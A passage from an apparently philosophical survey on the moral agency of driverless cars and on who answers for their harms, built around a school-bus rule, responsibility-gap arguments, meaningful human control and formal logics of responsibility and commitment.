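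If no one has written a rule into a learned planner, there is no text to consult. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes trained agents that came to use a particular symbol consistently for their own state, though nobody had stated that rule and the agents did not represent it as one. On the paper's account, the structural facts are the same whether the agents followed the rule or merely acted in accordance with it, so the answer depends on one's philosophical commitments. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) draws a related distinction between being able to state a rule that fits a system and knowing that the rule structures what the system does. So a company that tells a regulator "our planner follows the bus rule" can justifiably claim only that the planner's behavior has fitted the rule so far.

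A written check is better in this respect, because an inspector who read it would notice a four-minute clause. Some planners contain whole hierarchies of such rules. But the check still relies on learned perception to decide what counts as a school bus. If every bus in the training images was large and yellow, the system may have learned to detect large yellow vehicles instead, so it remains uncertain which vehicles the rule covers.

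### How much a moral agent needs

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent, which Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sets out. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, as any car's do. An implicit ethical agent has automatic ethical reactions to given situations, as a car would if an interlock cut its power behind a school bus. An explicit ethical agent has general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit the case, as a car would if it applied a principle about preventing harm to both the children and a patient in an ambulance. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them. Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that Moor associated full ethical agents with consciousness, intentionality and free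 will.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders ask for much less in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They define an agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which its states change. It is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. They treat morality as a threshold on observable behaviour, which a good agent always respects and an evil one sometimes crosses. None of this requires a mind, and *Artificial agents and their moral nature* defends the same position under the name "mind-less morality". Floridi and Sanders hold that such an agent can do wrong but cannot deserve blame, and that the proper response is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

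Deborah Johnson argued in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006) that computers cannot be moral agents. In her view, they have no mental states, so they cannot intend anything, and without intentions they cannot act in the sense that moral agency requires. But she held that computers, unlike rocks, are not morally neutral, because designers build their own purposes into them.

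Both theories would support having engineers examine the software after the incident in Austin, but they differ over what else to examine. Johnson thinks that we can judge a computer's behaviour only together with the intentions of the people who made and used it, and that calling the car an agent makes those people easier to forget. Floridi and Sanders could reply that hundreds of people contributed to the car, and that we can see it behaved badly long before we work out what each of them intended.

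In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser discuss autonomous weapons, but their argument bears on all autonomous machines. They doubt that anyone can reduce morality to rules that a machine could apply. They add that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be choosing for the right reasons, which they count against letting it kill. This second objection is more persuasive about killing than about waiting behind a bus. Why someone kills may well matter to the justice of a war, but most parents would surely care more that a car always waits for children than that its driver has good reasons for waiting.

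Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". She holds that without conscious experience they cannot have the moral understanding that responsibility requires. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that, given their purpose, praise and blame make sense only towards beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Courtenage replies that we blame, boycott and punish companies even though we know they feel nothing. This is a difficulty for Véliz, though perhaps we can blame a company only because people inside it can feel ashamed of what it did.

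Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently decide which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-humans are conscious. But a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check. A banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, yet shopkeepers accept notes without knowing whether it did. Gudmunsen considers such objections and thinks that restricting the argument to non-humans answers them. The restricted argument may show only that we could be wrong about machines without ever finding out.

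In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List also uses companies as a model for AI systems. He defines an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, has states encoding its goals, and can act on both. Companies and driverless cars can both meet this definition. To bear responsibility, an agent also needs knowledge, control, and the capacity to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them. List argues that a well-organised company can have all of these. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and it can be what Philip Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get an answer. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware could not support the same capacities, though he does not claim that any existing machine has them.

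The parallel between organisations and automated systems looks weaker when someone complains. If a mother writes to a company because its car drove past her daughter's bus, her letter will reach people who understand why she is angry and who may change the company's policy. The company can be reasoned with because it has staff who can understand her, and List answers that it does not matter how an organisation comes to be responsive to reasons, so long as it is. That seems right, but it leaves open whether anything without people inside it could be responsive in this way. A car that merely logged her complaint for its engineers would not be responding to her reasons.

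### Changing the facts about the bus

Nearly everyone who thinks machines could be moral agents requires them to respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known test for this in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about human responsibility. They consider a case where the process that actually led to an action stays the same, but the facts change so that there is sufficient reason to act otherwise. The test is whether the process would recognise that reason and whether it would act on it.

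A strongly reasons-responsive process would act otherwise in every case where there was sufficient reason to. That standard is too strict, since people who give in to temptation are still responsible for what they do. A weakly responsive process would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it in at least one case. Fischer and Ravizza eventually required something in between. The process must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones, and act on at least some of them. It must also be the agent's own. For a driverless car, the choice of which process to test matters a good deal. If the planner sends a query to a remote assistant and moves off on her answer, the process includes her, so the test partly assesses how she responds to reasons.

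The Texas bus rule can serve as a test case for comparing a hypothetical pure rule-follower, which applies the rule exactly and has no other guidance about buses, with a system that responds to the reasons behind the rule.

Suppose the bus is empty and has broken down with its arm stuck out. None of the three events that end the duty has occurred, so the rule-follower waits until a mechanic arrives. A reasons-responsive system would recognise that the children the rule protects are not there, but it would not necessarily drive past. It might be wrong about the empty seats, and the law against passing is itself a reason to stay. Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a rule often works by giving us reason not to act on our own assessment of the case. A driver who passes stopped buses whenever she judges them empty will eventually misjudge one. Even if the reasons-responsive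 system never passes the arm, it might respond to the empty bus by looking for the bus driver, asking for help or turning round.

Suppose children are on board and a police officer waves the car on. An officer's signal does not end the duty under the bus rule, so the rule-follower stays put. Drivers generally have to obey a police officer's directions, so a reasons-responsive system would normally go, after checking that the person is an officer and that no child is in front of the car. If the officer had his back to a boy who was still crossing, the system would wait, because the officer's authority gives no reason to hit the boy.

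If an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind while children are getting off, the rule-follower again does nothing and blocks the road. A reasons-responsive system would try to make room without passing the arm, perhaps by pulling onto the verge. If the ambulance had no siren or lights on, the system would have less reason to move.

Engineers could write all of these exceptions into the rule-follower's software, and it would then pass, so it also helps to test cases where the reason for the rule is present but the rule does not apply. Suppose the bus has stopped with its stop arm and lights broken, and children are climbing down. The bus rule no longer applies, and the rule-follower drives on at the speed limit unless some other rule stops it. A system that cares about the children, or acts as if it did, waits or creeps past. Engineers could write a rule for this case too, and Kripke's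 problem then returns, because any finite set of test results fits both a system that responds to reasons and one with a long list of exceptions. How a system handles unusual combinations of facts that nobody planned for is better evidence than how it handles any single change, though still not proof.

### Language models and the weak test

The argument that some machines already pass the weak form of the test concerns language models, not planners. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, says that current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, it is hard to be both an honest critic and a helpful friend when the friend has written a mediocre novel. Sekatskaya argues that no exact procedure can settle every such case, so a model must keep track of what users want and why. She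 suggests that a model that can respond to a user's reasons may also be able to respond to its own.

One answer is that responding to reasons and having reasons of one's own are different abilities. A navigation app responds to a driver's reasons for avoiding toll roads without having any reason of its own to avoid them. The weak test also requires only one case in which the system recognises a sufficient reason and acts on it. A car that recognised the emergency and made way when an ambulance was red, but never made way for white ambulances, would pass, though we would hardly trust it. Fischer and Ravizza asked for an understandable pattern to exclude such cases.

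Some evidence points the other way. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, cites Raphaël Millière's criticism (2025) that training produces only "shallow alignment". On this account, models learn surface habits, such as refusing certain requests, but cannot reason through conflicts between norms, so users can trick them by making honesty conflict with harmlessness. Sekatskaya takes these same conflicts as signs of responsiveness, but they are some evidence for her view only when a model handles them well.

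Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone can tell whether a model is committed to a rule by looking inside it. Researchers have trained probes to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, but some of these probes failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence. Keshet goes further and denies that reasons guide a model's outputs at all. Conduct alone is not a good guide either. A driver who once passes a school bus with its stop arm out, admits it and takes more care afterwards may be fully committed to the rule, while a self-driving car that has never done so may have no commitments.

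Fleig-Goldstein proposes looking for a "meta-reflective capacity", the ability to keep pursuing a goal as well as possible when one's own limitations change, by changing how one thinks. Suppose mud covers one of the car's cameras near a school. A car committed to stopping for buses would slow down, rely more on its other sensors and leave more room. Fleig-Goldstein holds that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for commitment to a norm. It does seem better evidence of commitment than a record of following the rule. But a chess program that searches differently when memory runs short appears to have the same capacity with respect to winning, and it would be odd to say that the program thinks it ought to win. Engineers can also program the response to mud in advance, as they can the exceptions to the bus rule.

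### Derived aims and instilled values

Another objection, which applies however a machine behaves, is that somebody else gave it its aims. Courtenage develops this objection with a story in which X wants Z to suffer. If X merely removes Y's other options, so that Y has to either slander Z or steal from him, Y may still be to blame, because he may genuinely want to do what he does. If X instead manipulates Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harm Z, Y is not to blame.

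On this view, designing a machine is like manipulating Y's mind, because the designers fix both what the machine will seek and what it can do. A company's founders also give it a purpose, but Courtenage thinks the objection does not apply to companies because they act through human members who can choose freely. He allows that it might not apply to a machine either, if the machine's design were loose enough.

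The usual reply is that nobody chooses their first values. Sekatskaya compares the moral sense evolution gave humans with the values a model learns from human writing and its developers' corrections. She imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, although they know they care about babies because their ancestors' children would not have survived otherwise. So a value can be fully ours even if it came from outside us.

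This reply defeats the general claim that an instilled aim can never be one's own. It is less effective against Courtenage, because evolution had no plan for us, whereas developers have plans for their products. Parents also have plans for their children, but children grow up and can examine what they were taught, and they reject some of it. This ability to revise seems to matter more than where the values came from, and the driverless car does not obviously have it. Sekatskaya's own conditions also raise doubts about the car. She counts it as a form of manipulation when developers overwrite a system's values without its consent, and a company does roughly that each time it corrects its cars with a software update.

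Gudmunsen argues that machines could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that designed systems usually cannot both do so and be autonomous. A machine that gets moral questions right by deferring to others is not responsible for its answers. As a solution, he suggests letting artificial agents evolve their own moral responses. This may have merit as research, but no sensible company would use such an agent to drive vehicles, because a planner that could reconsider whether to stop for school buses would be more dangerous than existing planners, even though it would be closer to moral agency.

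### Good conduct without moral agency

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think that nobody should be trying to build artificial moral agents. In "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (2019), they examined the reasons researchers had offered, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, and found none of them convincing. They argued that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that engineers can make a machine safe without giving it moral reasoning. A lift, for example, is safe because of how engineers built it, not because it understands that falling would hurt its passengers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a halt to the commercial development of artificial moral agents until their supporters produced better arguments.

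List disagrees about cars. His example is a car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage the mirror of a parked vehicle. Since nobody can anticipate every such situation, he concludes that the car must be able to reach reasonable moral decisions by itself. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they or their legal representatives can properly bear responsibility. His example doesn't quite support his conclusion, because engineers can decide in advance that a car should damage a mirror rather than hit a child. A better example would be the officer who waves the car on while a boy is still crossing, especially if nobody had thought of that case beforehand. Even then, the car would have to handle a new situation well, and whether only a moral agent could do that is a separate question.

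Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and do not follow rules in any robust sense, but thinks they could still be fit for morally sensitive work. His test is whether they reliably act as a good person would. He proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction, and illustrates them with an imaginary driverless public bus. He answers the charge that this is "moral fakery" by saying he would accept an actor who only plays a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people often make up their moral reasons afterwards too.

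The word "reliably" is a problem because an agent can be reliable in some situations and fail in others. Kant's shopkeeper is reliable until cheating is profitable, and the planner with the four-minute rule is reliable until a child takes six minutes to board. We care about people's reasons partly because they help us predict what people will do in situations we haven't seen. Someone who waits for the sake of the children will probably also wait when the arm is broken. That would be a good practical argument for wanting cars to act for moral reasons, if anyone could tell whether they did. Until then, van Wynsberghe and Robbins can say that we should test cars in more situations, keep them off roads where they haven't been tested, and make sure a human is responsible for what happens in the situations that remain untested.

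## Arguments on who answers for harm that nobody chose

Suppose a shadow falls across a school bus's stop arm. A human driver would hardly notice the shadow, but it prevents a driverless car from recognising the arm, and the car drives past the bus and breaks a boy's leg. The developer had tested the car thoroughly, nobody had come across the fault before, and the passenger was reading. The boy's parents would blame a human driver who passed an arm she could plainly see. Here they may find nobody who intended the harm, foresaw it or was careless, and they can't properly blame the car if it is not a moral agent. This looks like a responsibility gap, though philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they would matter.

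### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias applied the term to learning machines in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). One of Matthias's examples, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes, is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care over false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great financial and emotional harm. The argument that Matthias and Sparrow share has roughly these steps:

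1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, that it would happen.
2. Some learning systems cause harms that no developer, operator or user could control or foresee in this way.
3. The system cannot be morally responsible itself.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for those harms.
5. But somebody ought to be.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong. If the same requirement applied to traffic deaths, developers would have to keep learning systems off the road.

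Whether premise 2 is true depends on how specific the foresight has to be. If it is enough to know that some car will eventually pass a bus illegally, premise 2 is false of nearly every vehicle developer. But that general knowledge doesn't establish blame if putting the car on the road was a reasonable risk. Hospital staff know that a few patients will die of rare reactions to anaesthetics, and it doesn't follow that any of the staff are to blame when one does.

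Premise 5 also needs a defence. Da Silva points out that nobody in this debate thinks anyone must be responsible when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, though the owner may want someone to blame. He reports three conditions from Johannes Himmelreich (2019) that distinguish a responsibility gap from such a case: something with only minimal agency acted, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human being who had done the same would have been responsible for it. The car that missed the arm seems to meet all three. A car that hit a boy who ran out too late for any driver to stop would not meet the third, because we wouldn't have blamed a human driver.

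Some crashes look like responsibility gaps only because many people contributed to them. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, emphasised that the inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, while the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Lauwaert and Oimann treat the disaster as a problem of many hands, in which several people were responsible but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. If they are right, a vehicle developer can make responsibility easier to assign in such cases by recording who approved each change to the software, though records won't help if nobody was at fault.

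John Danaher described a related problem in "Robots, Law, and the Retribution Gap" (2016). People want to see someone punished after a serious harm, but when a robot caused the harm, there may be nobody who deserves it. He feared they would find a scapegoat. In the boy's case, this might be a junior engineer, or a remote assistant if the car had contacted one for help.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps, which Da Silva summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame for the boy's injury. In a moral accountability gap, the engineers are less able to reflect on their own part in it and explain what others did. In a public accountability gap, the parents can't obtain reasons for what the car did. An active responsibility gap can exist before any crash, if people at the company don't understand how their own work affects the car's behaviour. Da Silva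 objects that these problems have different causes and may need different solutions. For example, software that explains its decisions could give the parents reasons and still leave nobody to blame. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI produces accountability and active responsibility gaps but no culpability gap. A developer who accepted this would put less effort into deciding in advance who takes the blame, and more into training its staff and keeping logs that outsiders can read.

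### Denying the gap or its importance

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard objects to concluding that nobody is responsible merely because nobody is to blame. Da Silva reports that Tigard thinks other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some of these cases. So he rejects step 4, unless "responsible" means only "blameworthy". On this view, the developer should investigate the crash and explain it to the parents. An explanation would matter a lot to them, but they could understand why the car missed the arm and still feel that someone should make amends.

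Peter Königs mainly challenges premise 5. In "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he argues that neither the supposed consequences of a gap nor the ethics of war provides a good reason to worry about it. A developer that is liable without fault has a financial reason to fix its cars even if nobody can blame it, so a gap need not make developers careless, which is the obvious bad consequence.

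The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) raises the possibility that people should sometimes overcome their desire to blame, though it notes that blame can help defend shared values. Road safety may be an area where it is tolerable for nobody to be responsible for some harms. If driverless cars injured far fewer children than human drivers do, most parents would accept that a few of those injuries were nobody's fault. That would be no easier for the family of an injured child, and the argument holds only if the cars are safer.

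Lauwaert and Oimann hold that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. They accept premise 3 for present machines. They also say that developers must think even more carefully than other designers about what might go wrong, because they often can't predict what these systems will decide. This makes unpredictability harder to use as an excuse, since a developer that says nobody could have predicted the shadow has to show that it looked for such things.

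Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, go further. They argue that "ethics sinks" in public offices, arrangements in which responsibility gets lost, result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. In effect they reject premise 2, because somebody chose to build or buy a system that nobody can check or control. They want clear lines of human accountability and ways for staff to verify that a system is working. Their argument is persuasive about a company that keeps poor logs or can't say who approved an update, but less so about a rare shadow that careful people missed. A few such cases will probably remain however well a developer organises its work.

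### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He is concerned with answerability, a kind of responsibility for which he rejects premise 1. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this answerability strict because it doesn't require fault.

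His main example is Bernard Williams's imagined lorry driver, who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Because the driver caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions, the parents may demand an answer from him. He can simply answer that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Evidence that he took care can clear him of blame under strict answerability, whereas it would make no difference under strict liability in law.

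To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it requires. Someone who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed has reason to do the next best thing. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the victim's family. Kiener thinks answerability best explains what the driver owes them, but he doesn't claim his argument is conclusive.

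Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. We could also say that the driver should speak to the parents out of kindness, and that this doesn't make him responsible. But kindness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a bystander who saw the accident might be equally able to comfort the parents, yet they would not take the bystander's silence as an insult in the same way.

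Many people may have contributed to a driverless car's crash. In Kiener's example, Carol's software speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well. The car accelerates in fog and skids, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, and he extends this to testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Someone who contributed very little still has an obligation to answer, though it may be weaker. People are not answerable if their work would have caused the crash but something else caused it first, because their work did not cause it.

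If Kiener is right, the developer can't just tell the boy's parents that nobody was at fault. It must also explain what it did to guard against such crashes and acknowledge its part in this one. The duties he assigns to individuals are harder to accept. A tester who checked one component correctly probably doesn't insult the parents by not contacting them, and forty short statements from forty contributors might be worse for them than one full account from the company. Kiener admits that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. His view also doesn't refute the original argument about blame, since the parents may be entitled to many answers and still have nobody to blame.

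### Taking responsibility by choice

Someone might be able to become responsible for a harm by agreeing to be. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior military commander should write a "blank check" by accepting, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They would make this a condition of holding the command.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, replies that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, people can blame her whether or not she accepted blame beforehand. If she was not, accepting blame cannot make it appropriate, just as declaring that one deserves to be hated does not make it true. Kiener thinks people can instead take on answerability, before or after the harm, by communicating that they are doing so, much as a person gives permission by consenting. Kiener's book (2025) develops this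 idea alongside strict answerability.

A vehicle developer could therefore announce that it will answer for every crash in which its system was driving. The developer would then owe the boy's parents an explanation even if nobody had owed them one before. Whether an engineer was to blame would still depend on how careful they had been. Because the announcement would be voluntary, the companies with the most to explain might be the least willing to make it. Regulators could follow Champagne and Tonkens and make it a condition of the permit to operate.

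In "Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles" (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discussed who should bear the cost of a crash. They worried that very heavy liability could discourage manufacturers from developing cars that would save lives. They also thought it wrong to blame a user for failing to intervene if she had no real chance to. They favoured holding users financially responsible as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who uses such a car imposes a similar risk on others and it is largely luck whose car hits somebody. In a robotaxi fleet, the operator could buy the insurance and recover the cost through fares. A victim's family would be paid without anyone having to find a culprit, but the developer would have less reason to fix its cars unless the premiums rose with its crashes.

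### Meaningful human control

A developer can try to keep the car under human control even when nobody is steering, instead of asking afterwards whom to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for this in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

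*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can track some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to slow down, merge or yield, and still not track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Later work calls the immediate reasons proximal and the broader plans and values distal.

It isn't obvious whose reasons should guide a robotaxi near a school bus. The passenger may be late for a flight, the operator earns more from shorter trips, and the parents want the car to wait. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track the reasons people really have, even if those reasons don't motivate them. This would stop an operator from claiming meaningful control merely because its cars respond to its desire for profit. But if everyone has reason to protect children, a car that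 tracks this reason could be under anyone's control. Baum and colleagues answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. On this view, a fleet operator has its own duty to protect people near its cars, and the cars should track that duty.

A remote assistant may not satisfy the tracing condition, because she may not know what the car will do with her answer. An engineer who understood the weaknesses of the perception system and could withdraw cars from school routes would be a better candidate. The company would have to give the engineer real authority, because merely putting her name on a form would create the scapegoat that Danaher feared.

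Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge of an AI agent should specify in advance its purposes, its limits and when it should hand a decision to a human, then inspect its behaviour and revise these instructions. Inspecting single actions isn't enough. In their example, an AI secretary has a good reason for declining each meeting but over a week turns away mostly students. Similarly, a fleet could make hundreds of lawful drop-offs near a school gate that together crowd the crossing every morning. Baum and colleagues add that people should not deploy high-risk systems they can't oversee in this way. They aim to close a control gap by keeping risk at an acceptable level. A developer could do this and still have a crash that was nobody's fault, but on their view the person in charge would be strictly answerable for it.

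### A planner and an assistant

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an exact definition from logic for cases where several parties decide together. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The paper's examples are factories that may poison a river, but the definition also fits a planner and a remote assistant who each answer "go" or "wait" when a car has stopped behind a school bus. The bad outcome is passing the bus. The results below assume that the planner and the assistant decide without knowing each other's answer.

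| Planner | Assistant | If passing requires both to say "go" | If one "go" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | car passes, both responsible | car passes, nobody responsible |
| go | wait | car waits | car passes, nobody responsible |
| wait | go | car waits | car passes, nobody responsible |
| wait | wait | car waits | car waits |

If the car passes only when the planner and the assistant both say "go", either could have kept it still by saying "wait", so both are responsible. If one "go" is enough, neither could have guaranteed that the car would wait, because the other might have said "go", so nobody is responsible, even if the assistant said "wait" and only the planner said "go".

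It helps if they decide in order. Suppose the planner answers first and the assistant knows its answer. Let *p* and *a* stand for "the planner says go" and "the assistant says go". When one "go" is enough, the assistant is responsible if the car passes and she had an answer that would have stopped it:

(*p* or *a*) and not *p*, which is the same as *a* and not *p*.

The assistant is therefore responsible if the planner says "wait" and she says "go". This shrinks the gap from three rows to the two in which the planner says "go". In those rows, the planner is responsible for the gap itself, because if it had said "wait", the assistant would have been responsible if the car had passed. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, and they prove that if *n* parties each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower. In the two remaining rows, that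 party is the planner, which may not be able to bear responsibility at all.

Requiring both parties to say "go" avoids a responsibility gap but lets each blame the other. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion, and note that having the parties decide in order cannot remove it if it was present when they decided simultaneously. Giving one party the final say can avoid both problems. Waymo describes its assistants' answers as advice that the car may reject, which amounts to giving the planner the final say. An assistant who answers wrongly, as one did in Austin, could not then have guaranteed that the car would wait, so the definition makes the planner alone responsible. Jiang and Naumov themselves think that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

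Jiang and Naumov's main results show how hard it is to check a decision procedure for these defects. With two parties who each have two options, the table has four rows, which anyone can inspect by hand. With twenty, it has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, so engineers would describe the procedure with a logical formula instead. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking such a formula for diffusion is Π₂-complete and that checking it for gaps is Π₃-complete. Problems in these classes are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, and no method can solve them efficiently in every case unless a widely held conjecture of computer science is false. Checking that a procedure has neither defect is only Π₂-complete, so it is in this sense easier than checking for gaps alone. A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by letting only a few parties decide whether a car may pass a bus.

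The definition is open to doubt. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have guaranteed that they wouldn't collide, by driving on. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible and the lorry driver is not, even though the uncle was trying to obey the law. A driverless car that stopped for a school bus and was hit from behind could be responsible in the same sense.

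Kiener also reaches the opposite verdict when one "go" is enough. In another version of his example, Carol's software and Dan's settings would each have caused the crash alone, and he holds both fully answerable. Following Michael Zimmerman, he argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. This seems right, because if the definition captured all of responsibility, a company could free its planner and its assistant from it by letting either of them send the car past the bus, which would also make the car more dangerous. The result is better evidence that guaranteed prevention is too strict a test than that nobody would have to answer to the parents.

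### Making the system answer

The remaining option is to deny premise 3, or to change the law so that the premise no longer matters. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as it finds useful. A society could make an AI system subject to lawsuits and penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. One precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. Another is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with and that capped the owner's liability. The paper suggests that AI agents could similarly have to hold registered capital or insurance, and could lose their registration if they caused harm.

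Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems whose owner nobody can find, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A robotaxi fleet has a known operator with a permit and a bank account, so people it harms can sue the operator without the law making the system a legal person. Leibo and colleagues also worry that a known owner could escape liability by arguing that it did not control or foresee what its system did. A legislature can solve that problem more simply than by creating a new legal person, by making the owner liable regardless of control or foresight.

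Scholars disagree about whether penalties could work on the system itself. Leibo and colleagues say that penalties can deter, satisfy people's desire for justice, and remove or reform a faulty agent. Schmitz and Bryson reply that accountability requires something that responds to penalties, as people do because they value their time, money and rank. Lauwaert and Oimann similarly think it pointless to hold something responsible if people's reactions can't affect it, though they allow that moral practices may change. Deterrence doesn't obviously require suffering, since a trading program designed to protect its balance might respond to fines without feeling anything, though a planner with no money to lose wouldn't. Even the trading program would be avoiding a financial loss rather than accepting that it did wrong.

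It is also unclear what a court would punish. Leibo and colleagues warn that a penalised agent could copy itself and continue under a new identity. A fleet operator already runs the same software in many cars, so scrapping the car that hit the boy would leave that software on the road in the others. The public might feel that the guilty party had been punished, and might then put less pressure on the people who could fix the fault. Arresting a ship works largely because its owner wants it back and can respond to the penalty.

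A fund can pay the family without anyone pretending that the car is to blame, but how much they recover depends on the fund's size and structure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 cars has its own fund of $100,000 and that the boy's injuries cost $1 million. If the law treated each car as a separate person and capped the owner's liability at the car's fund, the family would recover a tenth of the cost while $299.9 million remained in the other funds. A pooled fund would avoid this, as would a rule that lets the family claim the rest from the company.

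## Formal models of commitment in logic and game theory

Logicians and game theorists have defined commitment precisely enough to determine when an agent has made a commitment and when it has broken one. Their definitions apply to people, companies and machines because they don't require the agent to understand what it is doing. In logic, a commitment is a goal with strict conditions for dropping it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people interact, treat it as something one party owes another. In game theory, it is a limit a player puts on its own later choices.

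### Goals that persist

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out principles for how a rational agent should balance its beliefs, goals and intentions. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who regarded intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out, and they made this commitment precise by stating when the agent may drop a goal. On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

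1. it has the goal that *p* will become true, and believes that *p* is not true yet;
2. it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

Intending an action then means having a persistent goal of doing it while believing one is about to do it. This excludes accidental success. If a driverless car gets lost on its way to a passenger and happens to stop beside her, it hasn't done what it intended.

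In these logics, an agent believes whatever holds in every situation it treats as possible, so even a car's stored estimate that a road is closed can count as a belief. The definition of commitment also depends on whether *p* is already true, not on whether the agent expects it to become true. In a puzzle by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, a man intends to rescue Little Nell from an approaching train. He is sure that he will succeed, so he concludes that she is in no danger and drops the intention. A planner would make the same mistake if it dropped the goal of braking as soon as it predicted that the car would stop.

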